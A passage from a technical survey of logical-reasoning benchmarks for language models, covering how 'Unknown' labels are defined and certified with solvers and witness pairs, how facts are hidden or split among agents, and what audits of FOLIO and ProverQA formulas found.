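Saparov and Mitchell say that ProofWriter's labels follow intuitionistic logic, a stricter logic in which refuting the negation of a statement is not enough to prove the statement. That explains the label of only one of the six items, "Charlie is kind". Charlie is cold and round, and anything that is round and not nice is not cold, so Charlie can't be not nice. In classical logic it follows that he is nice and therefore kind, but intuitionistic logic does not allow the step from "he can't be not nice" to "he is nice". The other five items can be settled using only the principle that a statement is false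 if assuming it leads to a contradiction. That principle also holds in intuitionistic logic, so the labels must follow a logic that is weaker still.

More recently, Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *TANSAR*, describe a memory system for language models that uses rules to reject inconsistent facts. They tested the rule component separately on 600 open-world D5 questions, and it agreed with the dataset's label every time. This does not contradict the points above, because the component uses the same method that produced the labels. It applies rules forward and returns True if it derives the statement, False if it derives the negation and Unknown if it derives neither. Given Gary's theory, it would return Unknown and agree with the wrong label.

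The two groups probably used the same questions. Abdulla and colleagues took theirs from the sample distributed with Logic-LM, an earlier system that combines language models with solvers, and Raza and Milic-Frayling say they followed Logic-LM's choice. The perfect agreement is still useful evidence that the labels contain no clerical errors and that ProofWriter's makers applied their procedure consistently, but it doesn't show whether "undetermined" is the right answer in classical logic. Abdulla and colleagues used a SAT solver for another dataset, and running it on these 600 questions would have settled this.

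Relabeling the dataset is straightforward because each theory has only a few individuals and a few attributes or relations, so a solver can settle both queries for every question. Whoever relabels it could also store the witness pairs, which would certify the remaining Unknown labels.

### The same English, two different labels

Later generators don't all use "Unknown" in ProofWriter's sense. Sanyal and colleagues designed ROBUSTLR to test whether models respond correctly when the logic of an item changes slightly. Its rules can have "or" in their conditions and "and" in their conclusions, but never "or" in a conclusion, because Sanyal and colleagues wanted the theories to be deterministic. This rules out facts that leave open which of several alternatives is true, as excluding loops did for Tafjord and colleagues.

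ROBUSTLR's generator sets the answers before it writes the rules. It gives each candidate statement the value 1 or 0, arranges the statements in levels, and connects statements of equal value on different levels with rules. Lowest-level statements with the value 1 become the facts, and the questions come from the highest level. The construction therefore determines each item's label, without a separate search for proofs.

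One part of the benchmark replaces rules with their contrapositives and keeps the label, since the meaning is the same. In Sanyal and colleagues' example, Charlie is tall, and if Erin is not kind, then Charlie is not tall. The label for "Erin is kind" is True. ProofWriter's procedure would label it Unknown, because the text's only rule applies only if Erin is not kind, and nothing establishes that.

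A model trained on one of these datasets and tested on the other would lose marks for answers that were correct under its training labels. LogicNLI defines its labels by forward reasoning and so matches ProofWriter on this example, whereas Reasoning Core uses a theorem prover, which would find the proof. Test designers who mix items from several generators should therefore recompute all the labels with the same two queries.

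Sanyal and colleagues also had three computer science graduate students answer a sample of the items. The students scored 0.81 out of 1 on the contraposed rules, compared with 0.76 for T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter language model that the researchers had trained on similar data. Contraposition is hard for people too, so an annotator would not reliably catch ProofWriter's errors.

### Cues that give the answer away

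Correct labels don't guarantee a good test, because a model may be able to guess them from features unrelated to the logic. Very high scores are a reason to suspect this. Tafjord and colleagues trained two versions of T5-11B and tested them on D5's open-world questions. The version that writes its answer and proof in one go was right on 99.4% of the unprovable questions. The other version was right on 99.9%. It derives one conclusion at a time until it finds no more, then looks among them for the statement or its negation.

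The step-by-step version imitates the procedure that produced the labels, so its score mainly shows that it rarely derives something that doesn't follow. It would also reproduce the wrong labels on items like Gary's. The one-go version's score is harder to interpret. After training on questions with proofs of up to three steps, it answered 93.7% of five-step questions correctly but gave a correct proof for only 35.1%. It may have guessed many of the answers from other features of the text, or it may have reasoned correctly and then made mistakes writing out long proofs.

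The number of rules is one feature that could help a model guess. In a theory without negation, an extra rule can only add conclusions, so a random statement is more likely to be provable, and less likely to be Unknown, when there are many rules. A model that just counts sentences would therefore do better than chance. According to Sanyal and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found in 2022 that language models pick up such statistics, including the numbers of facts, rules and negations.

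Balancing the labels across the whole dataset doesn't remove this cue, because theories with many rules may still have more provable statements than theories with few. Sanyal and colleagues instead balanced the labels within each theory. If a theory has equally many True, False and Unknown statements, its number of rules doesn't help predict a statement's label. True and False are easy to balance exactly, because negating a True statement gives a False one. For Unknown, they generated more theories than they needed and discarded the lopsided ones, so that balance is only approximate.

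They then tested the trained models on new items of the same type as the training data, and on sets where a small edit changes the logic, such as changing "tall" to "tall and round" in the earlier example about Charlie and Erin.

| | New items like the training data | Items with small logical edits |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| T5-Large | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| T5-3B | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| T5-11B | 0.94 | 0.61 |
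| Graduate students | not tested | 0.88 |

The scores run from 0 to 1. All the models date from before 2023, so the table is mainly evidence about the data. It shows that a model can score almost perfectly on template items and still have a poor grasp of the words "and", "or" and "not".

Four of the seven edited variants that test "and" are undetermined and labeled Unknown, and a model that overlooks the added condition will give an unfounded verdict on some of them. When Sanyal and colleagues removed all Unknown items from both training and testing, RoBERTa-Large's score on the edited items rose from 0.47 to 0.83. Some of that rise is expected, because choosing between two labels is easier than choosing among three. Each theory then had equal numbers of True and False items, so counting a theory's rules could not have helped. The model still scored well below its result on unedited items,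 so Sanyal and colleagues conclude that statistical cues are only part of the problem.

In *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers*, Gaskell, Miao and colleagues (2022) trained a second model to find edits that cause mistakes. This attacker could negate the question, delete sentences, or replace a fact with a rule from which the fact still follows. A solver recomputed the label after each edit. The model under attack, another version of RoBERTa-Large, had answered 99.3% of the original RuleTaker questions correctly. A single attempt per question caused mistakes 28.6% of the time, and the best of 16 attempts did so nearly half the time. The attacks succeeded on 19.3% of questions whose proofs used one sentence and on 47.4% of those whose proofs used three or more.

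Two kinds of mistake stood out. The model often accepted a statement because it appeared as a condition in some rule. Given a rule beginning "If Fiona is round and Dave is big", for example, it could answer that Dave is big. It also tended to keep its answer after the attacker deleted a fact that a long proof depended on. RuleTaker is a closed-world dataset, so such a deletion switches the label between True and False. In an open-world test, many of the same deletions would make the statement undetermined, and continuing to answer "true" would be unfounded. Gaskell and colleagues suspect that the model searches backwards from the question and stops too soon. They think shortcuts play only a minor part, because otherwise the model would have failed more often.

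Further training on both the original questions and the attacker's edited versions raised the model's accuracy on edited questions from 71.4% to 96.9%. Training and testing used the same few kinds of edits, so this result doesn't show that the model could handle other kinds.

The experiment also shows why a generator has to recompute the label after every edit, however small. Gaskell and colleagues tried two standard attack programs that replace words with synonyms on the assumption that the meaning stays the same. The programs appeared to cause errors 81% and 84% of the time. After the solver recomputed the labels, these rates fell to 22% and 10%, because most of the apparent errors were correct answers to the changed questions. Replacing "Mark is smart" with "Mark is intelligent" can break a proof, since the formulas treat "smart" and "intelligent" as unrelated attributes.

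## Withholding facts until a settled property becomes undetermined

A randomly generated item is undetermined by accident, because no rule happens to apply to Dave. For a verifier with partial access, the facts that would settle the check exist, but it can't see them. A tester can reproduce this by starting with facts that settle a property, hiding some of them, and running the solver again on the rest. Hiding half of a complete record, for example, reproduces the situation of the agent with 20 of 40 accounts.

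### Why hiding facts can't reverse a verdict

Each shown fact rules out some worlds. Hiding a fact lets some of those worlds back in and removes none. Suppose the full facts are consistent and the property is true in every world that satisfies them. Those worlds also satisfy the reduced facts, so the property can't become false in every world, and the verdict either stays "true" or becomes "undetermined". By the same argument, "false" can become "undetermined" but never "true". Logicians call this monotonicity and usually state it as the rule that adding facts never cancels a conclusion that already follows.

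Monotonicity also means that the solver has to find only one of the two witness worlds. Any world that satisfies the full facts also satisfies the reduced facts, so it can serve as the first witness. The second must satisfy the reduced facts and give the property the opposite value.

The guarantee fails for rules that allow exceptions. *BoardgameQA* (Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard example of Tweety. Penguins are birds, birds fly, and penguins do not fly, with the last rule taking priority over the second. If the record states that Tweety is both a bird and a penguin, "Tweety flies" is false. If we hide the penguin fact, only the rule that birds fly applies to Tweety, and the verdict changes to true.

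Rules like these are defeasible, meaning they hold unless a higher-priority rule defeats them. A defeasible conclusion about Tweety depends partly on there being no proof that Tweety is an exception, and hiding facts can remove such a proof. The closed-world assumption has the same weakness. If we delete the entry "a teaches A" from Reiter's database of teachers, the verdict on that statement changes from true to false rather than to undetermined.

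Many real requirements have exceptions, such as a policy that requires two-factor login unless the security team has granted an exemption. An agent that can't see the exemptions, and assumes accounts are non-exempt until shown otherwise, will wrongly report violations by exempt accounts that lack two-factor login. To make a test item with this policy undetermined, its author has to write the rule without that default, so that an account breaks the policy exactly when it lacks both two-factor login and an exemption. With the exemptions hidden, an account without two-factor login may or may not break the policy.

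### Why one deletion is often not enough

Hiding a fact used in one proof doesn't make the property undetermined if another proof remains. For example, adding the facts "Dave is young" and "Dave is white" to the theory about Anne, Charlie, Dave and Erin gives "Dave is rough" two separate proofs, because young people are smart (rule 5), white people are smart (rule 4), and smart people are rough (rule 3).

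| Shown facts about Dave | Verdict on "Dave is rough" |
|---|---|
| round, young, white | true |
| round, white | true |
| round, young | true |
| round | undetermined |

Only the last row gives an undetermined item. A tester who hid only "Dave is young" and assumed the item was now undetermined would penalise a verifier for correctly answering "true".

A minimal proof is a set of shown sentences that entails the property but would no longer do so if any one of them were missing. In general, the hidden sentences must include at least one from every minimal proof. Mathematicians call such a set a hitting set. Reiter made the idea well known in a 1987 theory of how to diagnose faulty machines. If a machine's behaviour shows that at least one component in a group must be faulty, the diagnosis has to include a component from that group, and the same holds for every such group.

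Rules are among the shown facts too, so a tester can also hide those. Rules 3 and 6 of the Dave theory are identical, which makes four minimal proofs of "Dave is rough":

- Dave is young, rule 5, rule 3
- Dave is young, rule 5, rule 6
- Dave is white, rule 4, rule 3
- Dave is white, rule 4, rule 6

No single sentence appears in all four, but five pairs of sentences each have at least one member in every one of the four. One pair is the two facts about Dave, and another is the two copies of the rule that smart people are rough. If that rule were not duplicated, hiding rule 3 alone would be enough to leave the property undetermined.

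The number of facts a tester must hide has little to do with the length of the proof. Consider a requirement that all 40 administrator accounts use two-factor login. If they all do, the proof needs all 40 observations, so hiding any one leaves the verdict undetermined. If three accounts lack it, each of the three alone shows that the requirement isn't met, so the verdict stays "false" until the tester has hidden all three.

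Solver developers describe minimal proofs in terms of unsatisfiability. When facts F entail property P, F and not-P together are unsatisfiable. A minimal unsatisfiable subset of this collection is an unsatisfiable subset that becomes satisfiable if any formula is removed. If F is consistent, each such subset contains not-P, and its other formulas are a minimal proof of P. A correction set is a set of formulas whose removal makes the collection satisfiable, so it must contain at least one formula from every minimal unsatisfiable subset.

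The relation also works in reverse. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), a paper on language models that give in to users who insist on a wrong answer, measures how many clues of a logic puzzle are needed to refute that answer. Its program finds the smallest set that includes at least one clue from every minimal correction set. A second solver searches directly for the smallest contradictory set, and it reproduced the recorded number for both questions in each of 12 pairs. Because this number measures the shortest refutation, it would be 1 in the case of the three accounts, but a tester has to hide three facts there.

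Listing every proof is often impractical, since some ProofWriter questions have over 3,000. A tester can avoid the list by working from worlds instead:

1. Decide which sentences must stay visible, for example all the rules.
2. Ask the solver for a world where those sentences are true, the property has the opposite value, and as few of the other facts as possible are false.
3. Hide the facts that are false in that world.

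The world from step 2 and any world that satisfies the full facts both satisfy everything still visible, and together they form a witness pair. In the Dave theory with its rules kept visible, if Dave isn't rough, he can't be smart, so he can be neither young nor white. Step 3 hides exactly those two facts. If step 2 has no solution, the sentences that must stay visible already settle the property.

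A dataset's own list of proofs can't safely replace the solver, because the list may be incomplete. ProofWriter's list, for example, leaves out proofs by contraposition. When an item states that red things are round, that Bob is not round, and that Bob is not red, the only recorded proof of "Bob is not red" is the statement itself. Hiding that statement leaves no recorded proof, but it still follows from the other two.

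### Matched pairs and missing facts

Two items form a matched pair if they share their rules and property but differ in one decisive fact, so that the property is settled in one and undetermined in the other. The last two rows of the table about Dave are an example. A verifier that gives the same answer to both items gets at least one wrong, so it can't get a whole pair right by always answering "true" or always answering "undetermined". Pairs also show whether a verifier keeps its answer after the fact supporting it is removed, a behavior that Gaskell and colleagues observed.

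Deleting a fact shortens the text, which could become a cue that the answer is "undetermined". To avoid this, the tester can replace "Dave is young" with "Dave is quiet", a fact no rule uses, and run the solver again. It also helps to include items missing a fact that doesn't affect the answer, such as "Erin is quiet". Otherwise, a verifier could score well by answering "undetermined" whenever a fact is missing.

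Minimal sets of facts are a convenient source of pairs. *ZebraLogic* (2025) contains grid puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house and with what attributes. Its generator starts from a solution and a long list of true clues, then deletes clues as long as a SAT solver confirms that the solution is still the only one. It stops when deleting any remaining clue would admit a second solution, with 10.4 clues left on average.

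That makes the grid undetermined, but not necessarily every question about it. For example, the solutions may differ only in where two pets live, so the house colours are still determined. Whether the deleted clue is true is always undetermined, because the original solution satisfies it and any new solution must violate it. A new solution that satisfied it would also have solved the original puzzle, which had only one solution. For other questions, the tester has to check with the solver.

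ProofWriter's abduction task does the reverse, turning an undetermined item into a settled one. Given a theory and a statement that doesn't follow from it, a model must list every fact that, if added on its own, would make the statement provable, excluding the statement itself. Tafjord and colleagues produced the answers by listing all possible statements and candidate facts, which is feasible because the theories are small, and testing each combination with a theorem prover.

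The abduction version of D5 has 35,213 questions. On average, a question has 1.2 missing facts that would each complete a proof, and the maximum is nine. For roughly 30% of the test questions, no single fact appears to be enough. The T5-11B model that Tafjord and colleagues trained on similar questions listed exactly the right facts 93.5% of the time. It found 98.7% of the facts that complete a one-step proof, but 78.1% of those that complete a five-step proof.

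Such lists show which single facts would turn an undetermined item into the settled half of a pair, and which facts a tester must not add as filler. Avoiding bad filler requires a complete list. The printed answer for "Dave is rough" omits "Dave is white", so a tester who relied on it might replace "Dave is young" with "Dave is white" and label "Dave is rough" undetermined when it is true. The added fact must also be consistent with the theory, since anything can be proved from contradictory facts. A verifier that could produce such a list would be more useful than one that only answers "undetermined", because it could identify what to look up next. The benchmark QuestBench tests this skill.

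### Changing facts until the answer is unknown

BoardgameQA makes its undetermined items by changing facts, rules or priorities instead of hiding them. Each item describes animals playing a board game and gives facts, rules that may conflict, and an order of priority among the rules. To make an item labelled "proved", the generator works backwards from a question. It picks a rule that would answer the question, then rules or facts that would meet that rule's conditions, and continues until the proof has the intended number of steps.

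To turn it into an "unknown" item, the generator applies random changes and runs a solver for defeasible rules on the changed theory, repeating until the solver derives neither the statement nor its negation. There are four kinds of change:

- replacing the predicate (the attribute or action) in a fact or rule
- adding or removing a "not"
- replacing one fact with another
- reversing the priority of two rules

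In one item, a frog with $81 builds a power plant if it has more money than the lion, who has $48, and the dog, who has $3, combined. Cutting the frog's money to $50 leaves it with $1 less than their combined $51, so the rule no longer applies and the answer becomes unknown.

Running the solver after each change shows whether the edits so far are enough. But changing the frog's money from $81 to $50 contradicts the original fact instead of withholding it, so the item tests whether a verifier notices that a condition fails, not whether it notices that evidence is missing. "Unknown" also means only that the defeasible rules produce no conclusion either way, which is a different guarantee from the one a witness pair provides.

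Some of the "proved" items are undetermined by the strict definition because Kazemi and colleagues deliberately leave out background knowledge that a model should supply. For example, an item may state that the dog is in Montreal and give a rule about animals in Canada, without stating that Montreal is in Canada. A verifier told to use only the shown facts would correctly answer "undetermined" but be marked wrong. A test author can avoid this by stating the missing fact or by telling the verifier that it may use general knowledge.

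In the 2023 results, unfounded verdicts became more common as proofs got longer. A version of Google's PaLM 62B tuned on the task correctly answered "unknown" on 268 of about 333 unknown items in the one-step set, but on only 2 in the two-step set. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that when there are too many possible proofs to check, the model starts on one that may not work out.

### Splitting the facts among several agents

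A tester can give the hidden facts to a second agent instead of discarding them. In a certified split, the facts together settle the property, but no single agent's share does. Logicians say a group has distributed knowledge of a statement when the statement follows from everything the members know between them, even if no member knows it.

Suppose every account is required to use two-factor login. One agent reads accounts 1 to 20, another reads accounts 21 to 40, and all 40 comply. Each agent alone should answer "undetermined", but together they can establish "true". If account 7 lacks two-factor login, whichever agent reads it can refute the requirement alone, however the accounts are divided. For the joint verdict to be "false" while each agent alone should still answer "undetermined", the refutation must depend on facts from both shares. This happens if the requirement is that nobody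 owns two administrator accounts, and Ann owns accounts 7 and 33 while nobody else owns more than one.

Certifying a split of the facts among agents requires a proof that the combined facts settle the property and, for each agent, a world that fits the agent's share but gives the opposite answer. By monotonicity, any world that satisfies the combined facts also satisfies every share, so each share allows both answers.

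A limited search of multi-agent benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 found none that certifies its splits in this way. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest in *The Collaboration Tax*. They divide each of 32 kinds of puzzle between two language models and require that neither half alone determine the answer. Deterministic programs, including a SAT-style solver for constraint puzzles, compute the correct answers. But Sun and colleagues present the requirement as a design principle and don't mention running the solver on each half. In their family-tree task, each parent link goes to one agent. The full list of answers requires both halves, but an agent can find an answer alone when its half contains all the links that answer depends on.

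The experiment still gives evidence about how models handle a partial view. A single agent given the two halves separately scored 93% to 99% as high as it did on the undivided puzzle, while pairs of agents did much worse. Sun and colleagues found that failed pairs often made claims that neither agent's view supported. In one street-map puzzle, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced a combined map before its partner had described anything usable, and put walls where neither view had them. Pairs recovered about 38% of the loss when instructed to cite the source of each claim, question the partner, write out the combined facts and recheck the answer.

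In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. For each decision, they look for a set of facts that are jointly sufficient and individually necessary, then divide the facts among agents. Across eight models, dividing the facts lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points compared with giving them all to one model. Language models check whether each fact is necessary, and a second model repeated the checks for a sample of cases. If a model can't reach the decision without a fact, that is evidence the fact is necessary, but the model may have missed another way to reach the decision.

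Other benchmarks make weaker or different claims. *MASBench* (2026) divides chains of evidence between two agents so that neither has enough, again by design. *Silo-Bench* (2026) distributes data for computations such as sorting a list. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) counts knowledge as partitioned when no participant holds all of it. By that definition, a participant could lack one irrelevant fact and still hold a complete proof.

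That weaker condition is enough when the set of facts is minimal. Every clue in a ZebraLogic puzzle is necessary, so an agent that lacks even one can't determine the grid. Any division that gives no agent all the clues is therefore a certified split for the whole grid, and the solving done to generate the puzzle already guarantees this.

In hidden-profile tasks, which psychologists devised to study group decisions, the information that everyone shares favours the wrong option, and the group finds the right one only by pooling what each member knows privately. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) presents 65 such tasks. Groups of language models scored 30.1%, against 80.7% for single agents with all the information. A partial view can point to the wrong answer in these tasks because the agents weigh evidence, and more evidence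 can change which option is favoured. Under classical entailment, a subset of consistent facts can leave the answer undetermined but can't entail the wrong one.

### When a view settles a query

Database researchers study a more general version of this question. A view is a query whose results a user may see while the rest of the database stays hidden. Views determine another query if any two databases that give the same results on every view also give the same answer to that query. Showing that they don't requires two databases that match on every view but differ on the query, which is another form of witness pair. Alan Nash, Luc Segoufin and Victor Vianu studied this problem in *Views and Queries: Determinacy and Rewriting*. *The First Order Truth behind Undecidability of Regular Path Queries Determinacy* (2018) notes that the problem is important for privacy, where the aim is to publish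 views that don't reveal the answer.

The problem is undecidable even for conjunctive queries, which ask for entries that meet several conditions joined by "and", such as people who own an administrator account and approve payments. Gogacz and Marcinkowski proved this for databases that may be infinite in *The Hunt for a Red Spider* (2015), and published a proof for finite ones the following year.

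This result rules out a program that takes any such views and any such query and always reports correctly whether the views are enough. A solver can still certify individual test items, because each item concerns one set of shown facts, while determinacy concerns every possible database. For example, permission to read 20 of 40 accounts doesn't determine whether all 40 use two-factor login, but an agent with that permission can answer no if it finds an account without it.

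Simpler permissions are easier to analyse. *Determinacy of Real Conjunctive Queries. The Boolean Case* (2021) notes that the problem is decidable when each view returns a single column, even if the queries can also use "or". *A Decidable Case of Query Determinacy* (2024) covers views that only select rows and columns, a common form of read permission.

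## Natural English with attached logic: FOLIO and ProverQA

Template sentences such as "Dave is rough" match their formulas exactly, but they don't resemble the policies and reports that a verifier reads in practice. FOLIO and ProverQA attach formulas to more natural English. People wrote FOLIO's stories and formulas by hand. For ProverQA, a prover built the logic first, and a language model then put it into words. A solver can certify the labels in both datasets only for the formulas, and audits of FOLIO have found many formulas that differ in meaning from the English.

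### Stories that people wrote

For *FOLIO*, Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022) had computer science students and researchers write short stories, each with premises and a few conclusions labelled True, False or Unknown. Every sentence is paired with a first-order formula. The revised version of the paper reports 1,430 conclusions over 487 sets of premises, which took 980 hours of work.

For 304 of the stories, the writers clicked through random Wikipedia pages until they found a topic. One such story is about wild turkeys, and its premises amount to this:

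- There are six types of wild turkey: Eastern, Osceola, Gould's, Merriam's, Rio Grande and Ocellated.
- Tom is a wild turkey.
- Tom is not an Eastern, Osceola, Gould's, Merriam's or Rio Grande wild turkey.

Under the formula for the first premise, every wild turkey belongs to at least one of the six types. Tom is a wild turkey and the other premises rule out five types, so "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" is True. "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" is False because it contradicts a premise.

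The third conclusion, "Joey is a wild turkey", is Unknown. In world A, Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey and Joey is not a turkey. World B is the same except that Joey is also an Ocellated wild turkey. He needs a type there because the first premise requires every wild turkey to have one. Both worlds satisfy all the premises, so they form a witness pair.

The other 183 stories began as abstract templates. A program chained together syllogisms, which are two-premise arguments such as "all S are M, all M are P, so all S are P", and the writers replaced the letters with categories from real life. One template in the first version of the paper has these premises:

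- All M are P, and all S are M.
- Everything is either S or A.
- All A are B, and all D are B.
- No C are B.
- The individual a is either a C or a P.

The template correctly labels "a is an S" Unknown, because the individual can be only S, M and P, or only A, B and P.

The second conclusion, labeled True, is that a can't be "either an A or a B" if it is "either a C or a D". As printed, it doesn't follow from the premises. If a is S, M, P, B and D but neither A nor C, every premise holds but the conclusion is false, because a is a D and also a B. This is so whether or not "either ... or" allows both options, so the correct verdict is "undetermined". The mistake may be only a misprint, but it shows how hard such chains are to check by eye.

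Reviewers compared each formula with its English and added everyday knowledge that a proof would need. For example, a solver given only that Lyon is in France and that France is in Europe would find it undetermined whether Lyon is in Europe, because no premise states that location is transitive.

Han and colleagues then used an inference engine, adapted from a Stanford course, to check that the formulas gave the intended labels. The engine puts the formulas in a standard form, searches for contradictions much as Vampire does, and outputs True, False or Unknown. It doesn't output any worlds, so its Unknown label is weaker evidence than a witness pair.

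### Logic first, words second

Writing stories by hand is slow, and new ones are expensive to make once language models have seen the old ones in training. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation*, automated the work. Their benchmark, ProverQA, has 1,500 items, which a program makes in five steps:

1. It picks a name, such as Sawyer, and a keyword, such as "elegant", and a language model writes a background story around them.
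2. It sets the truth value of a goal, which at this stage is only a symbol, and draws a rule that could lead to it, such as "if f1 and f2, then f3". The theorem prover Prover9 works out the values that f1 and f2 must have.
3. It treats f1 and f2 as new goals and repeats step 2 until the chain is long enough. Easy items need one or two reasoning steps, medium items three to five, and hard items six to nine.
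4. It adds distracting facts and rules. Some concern other people, and others concern Sawyer but don't help to settle the goal.
5. A language model gives each symbol a meaning that suits the story and writes the sentences, which the program shuffles.

Qi and colleagues work backwards from the goal because premises drawn at random may not fit together. In their example of a bad set, Sawyer is a poet, a visitor from Mars and a fluffy Maine Coon cat.

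Undetermined facts can arise from rules with an exclusive "or", which is true when exactly one of its two parts is true. Qi and colleagues give the rule "if exactly one of d1 and d2 is true, then f1 is true", where d1 is true and d2 is undetermined. In words, the shown facts might be:

- Sawyer is a poet.
- If Sawyer is either a poet or a musician, but not both, then he is famous.

The premises don't determine whether Sawyer is a musician. If he is only a poet, the rule makes him famous, but if he is both, the rule doesn't apply and he can be unknown to the public. "Sawyer is famous" is therefore undetermined if no other sentence bears on it.

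The wording step can change the logic. For each rule, the language model writes a version about everyone and a version about the one person, and the program uses the first unless the model judges it contrary to common sense. "Everyone is either a musician or a poet, but not both" fails that test because there are other professions, so the item states this only of Sawyer. A rule about everyone implies more than a rule about Sawyer, and it could contradict what the distracting sentences state about the people in them. Running the solver again on the final rules is therefore safest.

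### Where the reader and the prover part ways

Suppose a tester adds the sentence "Joey is an Ocellated wild turkey" to the turkey story and asks again whether Joey is a wild turkey. Any reader will answer "true". But FOLIO's formula means only that every wild turkey has one of the six types, not that anything of those types is a wild turkey, and a solver treats "OcellatedWildTurkey" as a single name with no parts.

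The solver will therefore return a witness pair of two worlds. Joey is an Ocellated wild turkey in both, but he is a wild turkey only in the first. A program can confirm that both worlds satisfy the formulas. But the second world makes no sense in English, so a test that relied on the certificate would mark the reader's correct answer as an unfounded verdict.

That formula omits something the English plainly means. Other sentences have more than one defensible meaning. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) call a sentence ambiguous if people using a fixed vocabulary could reasonably defend formulas that aren't equivalent. The table takes four of the patterns they found and adds, for each, a property that separates the two readings.

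| Sentence | Weaker reading | Stronger reading | Property that is undetermined on the weaker reading and true on the stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some pets are not mammals. | at least one pet | at least two pets | At least two pets are not mammals. |
| Peter's pets are all either monkeys or birds. | possibly both | never both | None of Peter's pets is both a monkey and a bird. |
| An organisation is non-profit if it has a charitable mission, keeps its profits from its owners and relies on donations. | these conditions are enough | these conditions are enough and necessary | Every non-profit organisation has a charitable mission. |
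| The cube is red. | there is a red cube | there is a red cube and no other cube | There is only one cube. |

In every row, the weaker reading leaves the property undetermined and the stronger one settles it. Monotonicity explains this, since a stronger reading rules out more worlds. Ambiguity is therefore a particular danger for undetermined items, because someone who reads slightly more into a sentence than its formula contains may have good grounds for a definite answer.

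Brunello and colleagues had to choose one reading of each pattern for their corrected data. They took the stronger reading of "either ... or" and generally the weaker one in the other three rows. Their corrected files mark the affected items, so a tester can leave them out.

### What the audits of FOLIO compared

Most audits of FOLIO use its validation split, which has a little over 200 conclusions. LINC's developers did an early one. Their system has a language model translate each problem several times, runs a prover on each translation, and takes the majority answer. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) reports that LINC's developers removed 22 items with unbalanced brackets, a label that disagreed with the formulas, or different numbers of premises and formulas. A program can find all three faults without interpreting the English.

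Other researchers have compared the labels with a solver's results. Abdulla and colleagues found agreement on 187 of 199 items, or 94.0%. When Brunello and colleagues ran Z3 on the original formulas, its results differed from the labels 18% of the time. Differences in how the two groups handled broken formulas might explain part of the gap. Agreement shows only that a label matches its formulas, and both can misrepresent the English text.

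Pei, Du and Jin (2025), in *FoVer*, had a language model translate the English again, so that errors in FOLIO's own formulas couldn't affect the result. They report that their method can help find annotation errors, but it also flags many correct labels. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the translator and no added background knowledge, it failed to reproduce about 60 of 203 labels, counting cases where the generated code didn't run. Brunello and colleagues, who checked the labels by hand, corrected 17. If their count is about right, most of the 60 failures came from the translation.

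The audit by Brunello and colleagues is the most thorough because people compared the English with the formulas. A doctoral student and a research fellow, both trained in logic, each reviewed half of the validation split and then checked the other's half. They disagreed about whether a formula was correct in 9.1% of cases and settled every disagreement by discussion.

The split's 275 entries consist of 73 sets of premises and 202 conclusions. The reviewers found wrong formulas in 117 entries, or 42.5%. An earlier version of the audit put the share at 39%. Of the 117 entries, 29 had errors of form, such as missing brackets or misspelled names, and the other 88 had well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning. The 17 corrected labels are 8.4% of the 202 conclusions. The reviewers judged 49 entries ambiguous, and 37 of those also had a wrong formula.

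Brunello and colleagues then measured how well three language models translate FOLIO into logic, giving a model credit only if its formula was equivalent to the reference. Correcting both the references and the vocabulary given to the models raised the scores by 11 to 23 percentage points, so the gain doesn't come from the references alone. Google's Gemma 4 31B went from 50.9% to 74.2%. These scores measure translation and don't show how many more verdicts the models would get right.

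### Why most of the labels survive

Part of the gap between 42.5% and 8.4% comes from how Brunello and colleagues count. They count a set of premises, which has about six sentences, as wrong if any sentence in it is wrong. They estimate that the split contains about 640 sentences. If each faulty entry had only one faulty sentence, 18% of the sentences would be wrong. Some entries have several, so the true share is higher, but it may still be well below 42.5%.

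A wrong sentence also affects only the verdicts that depend on it. Suppose "Osceola" were misspelled in the formula for "Tom is not an Osceola wild turkey". The misspelled name would not match any of the six listed types, so the solver could no longer rule out that Tom is an Osceola. "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" would change from true to undetermined. "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" would still be false because of a separate premise, and Joey's case would still be undetermined.

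FOLIO's labels don't depend entirely on the formulas either. The writers gave each conclusion a truth value when they wrote the story, so a label can be correct for the English text even if the formula is wrong.

An undetermined label can remain for a worse reason, as in a story about a school club. Members who often perform in talent shows are engaged with school events, and those who don't are inactive and chaperone dances. No chaperone is a student at the school. Bonnie, a member, is either both engaged and a student, or neither. The conclusion "Bonnie performs in school talent shows often" is labeled Uncertain.

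That label is correct, because the premises allow Bonnie to be either an engaged student who performs or an inactive chaperone who isn't a student. But the original formulas misspell her name and the word "student", and they contain a variable that refers to nobody in particular. The conclusion's formula also uses "Perform", while the premises use "PerformOftenIn". The solver would therefore find the conclusion undetermined even if someone repaired the other errors and added a premise, using "PerformOftenIn", that Bonnie often performs.

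Comparing labels with a solver's verdicts therefore catches faults more reliably in settled items than in undetermined ones. If an item labelled True has mismatched names, the proof usually breaks, the solver returns "undetermined", and the disagreement exposes the fault. The same fault in an item labelled Unknown goes undetected because the solver's answer still matches the label. Careless formalisation tends to disconnect facts from one another, so it can accidentally produce undetermined items with valid witness pairs.

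A program can look for such accidents by listing every undetermined item whose property contains a name that the premises never use. A person still has to read those items, because some may be sound. Joey's item is sound even though his name doesn't appear in the turkey premises.

### When the formulas contradict each other

Some translation errors instead let the solver prove too much. Canoğlu and Qara found this while testing a method that combines a language model with Prover9. The model writes a proof step by step and gives a verdict. If the verdict is "undetermined", the program adds the steps that Prover9 has confirmed to the formalised premises and tries to prove the property. If that fails, it tries to prove the negation. If either proof succeeds, the program changes the verdict to match.

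Across five models and four datasets, including FOLIO and ProverQA, the program changed 378 verdicts, 326 of them correctly. Of the 52 wrong changes, 19 replaced a correct "undetermined" with a verdict the facts didn't support. The other 33 replaced an incorrect "undetermined" with the opposite of the right answer.

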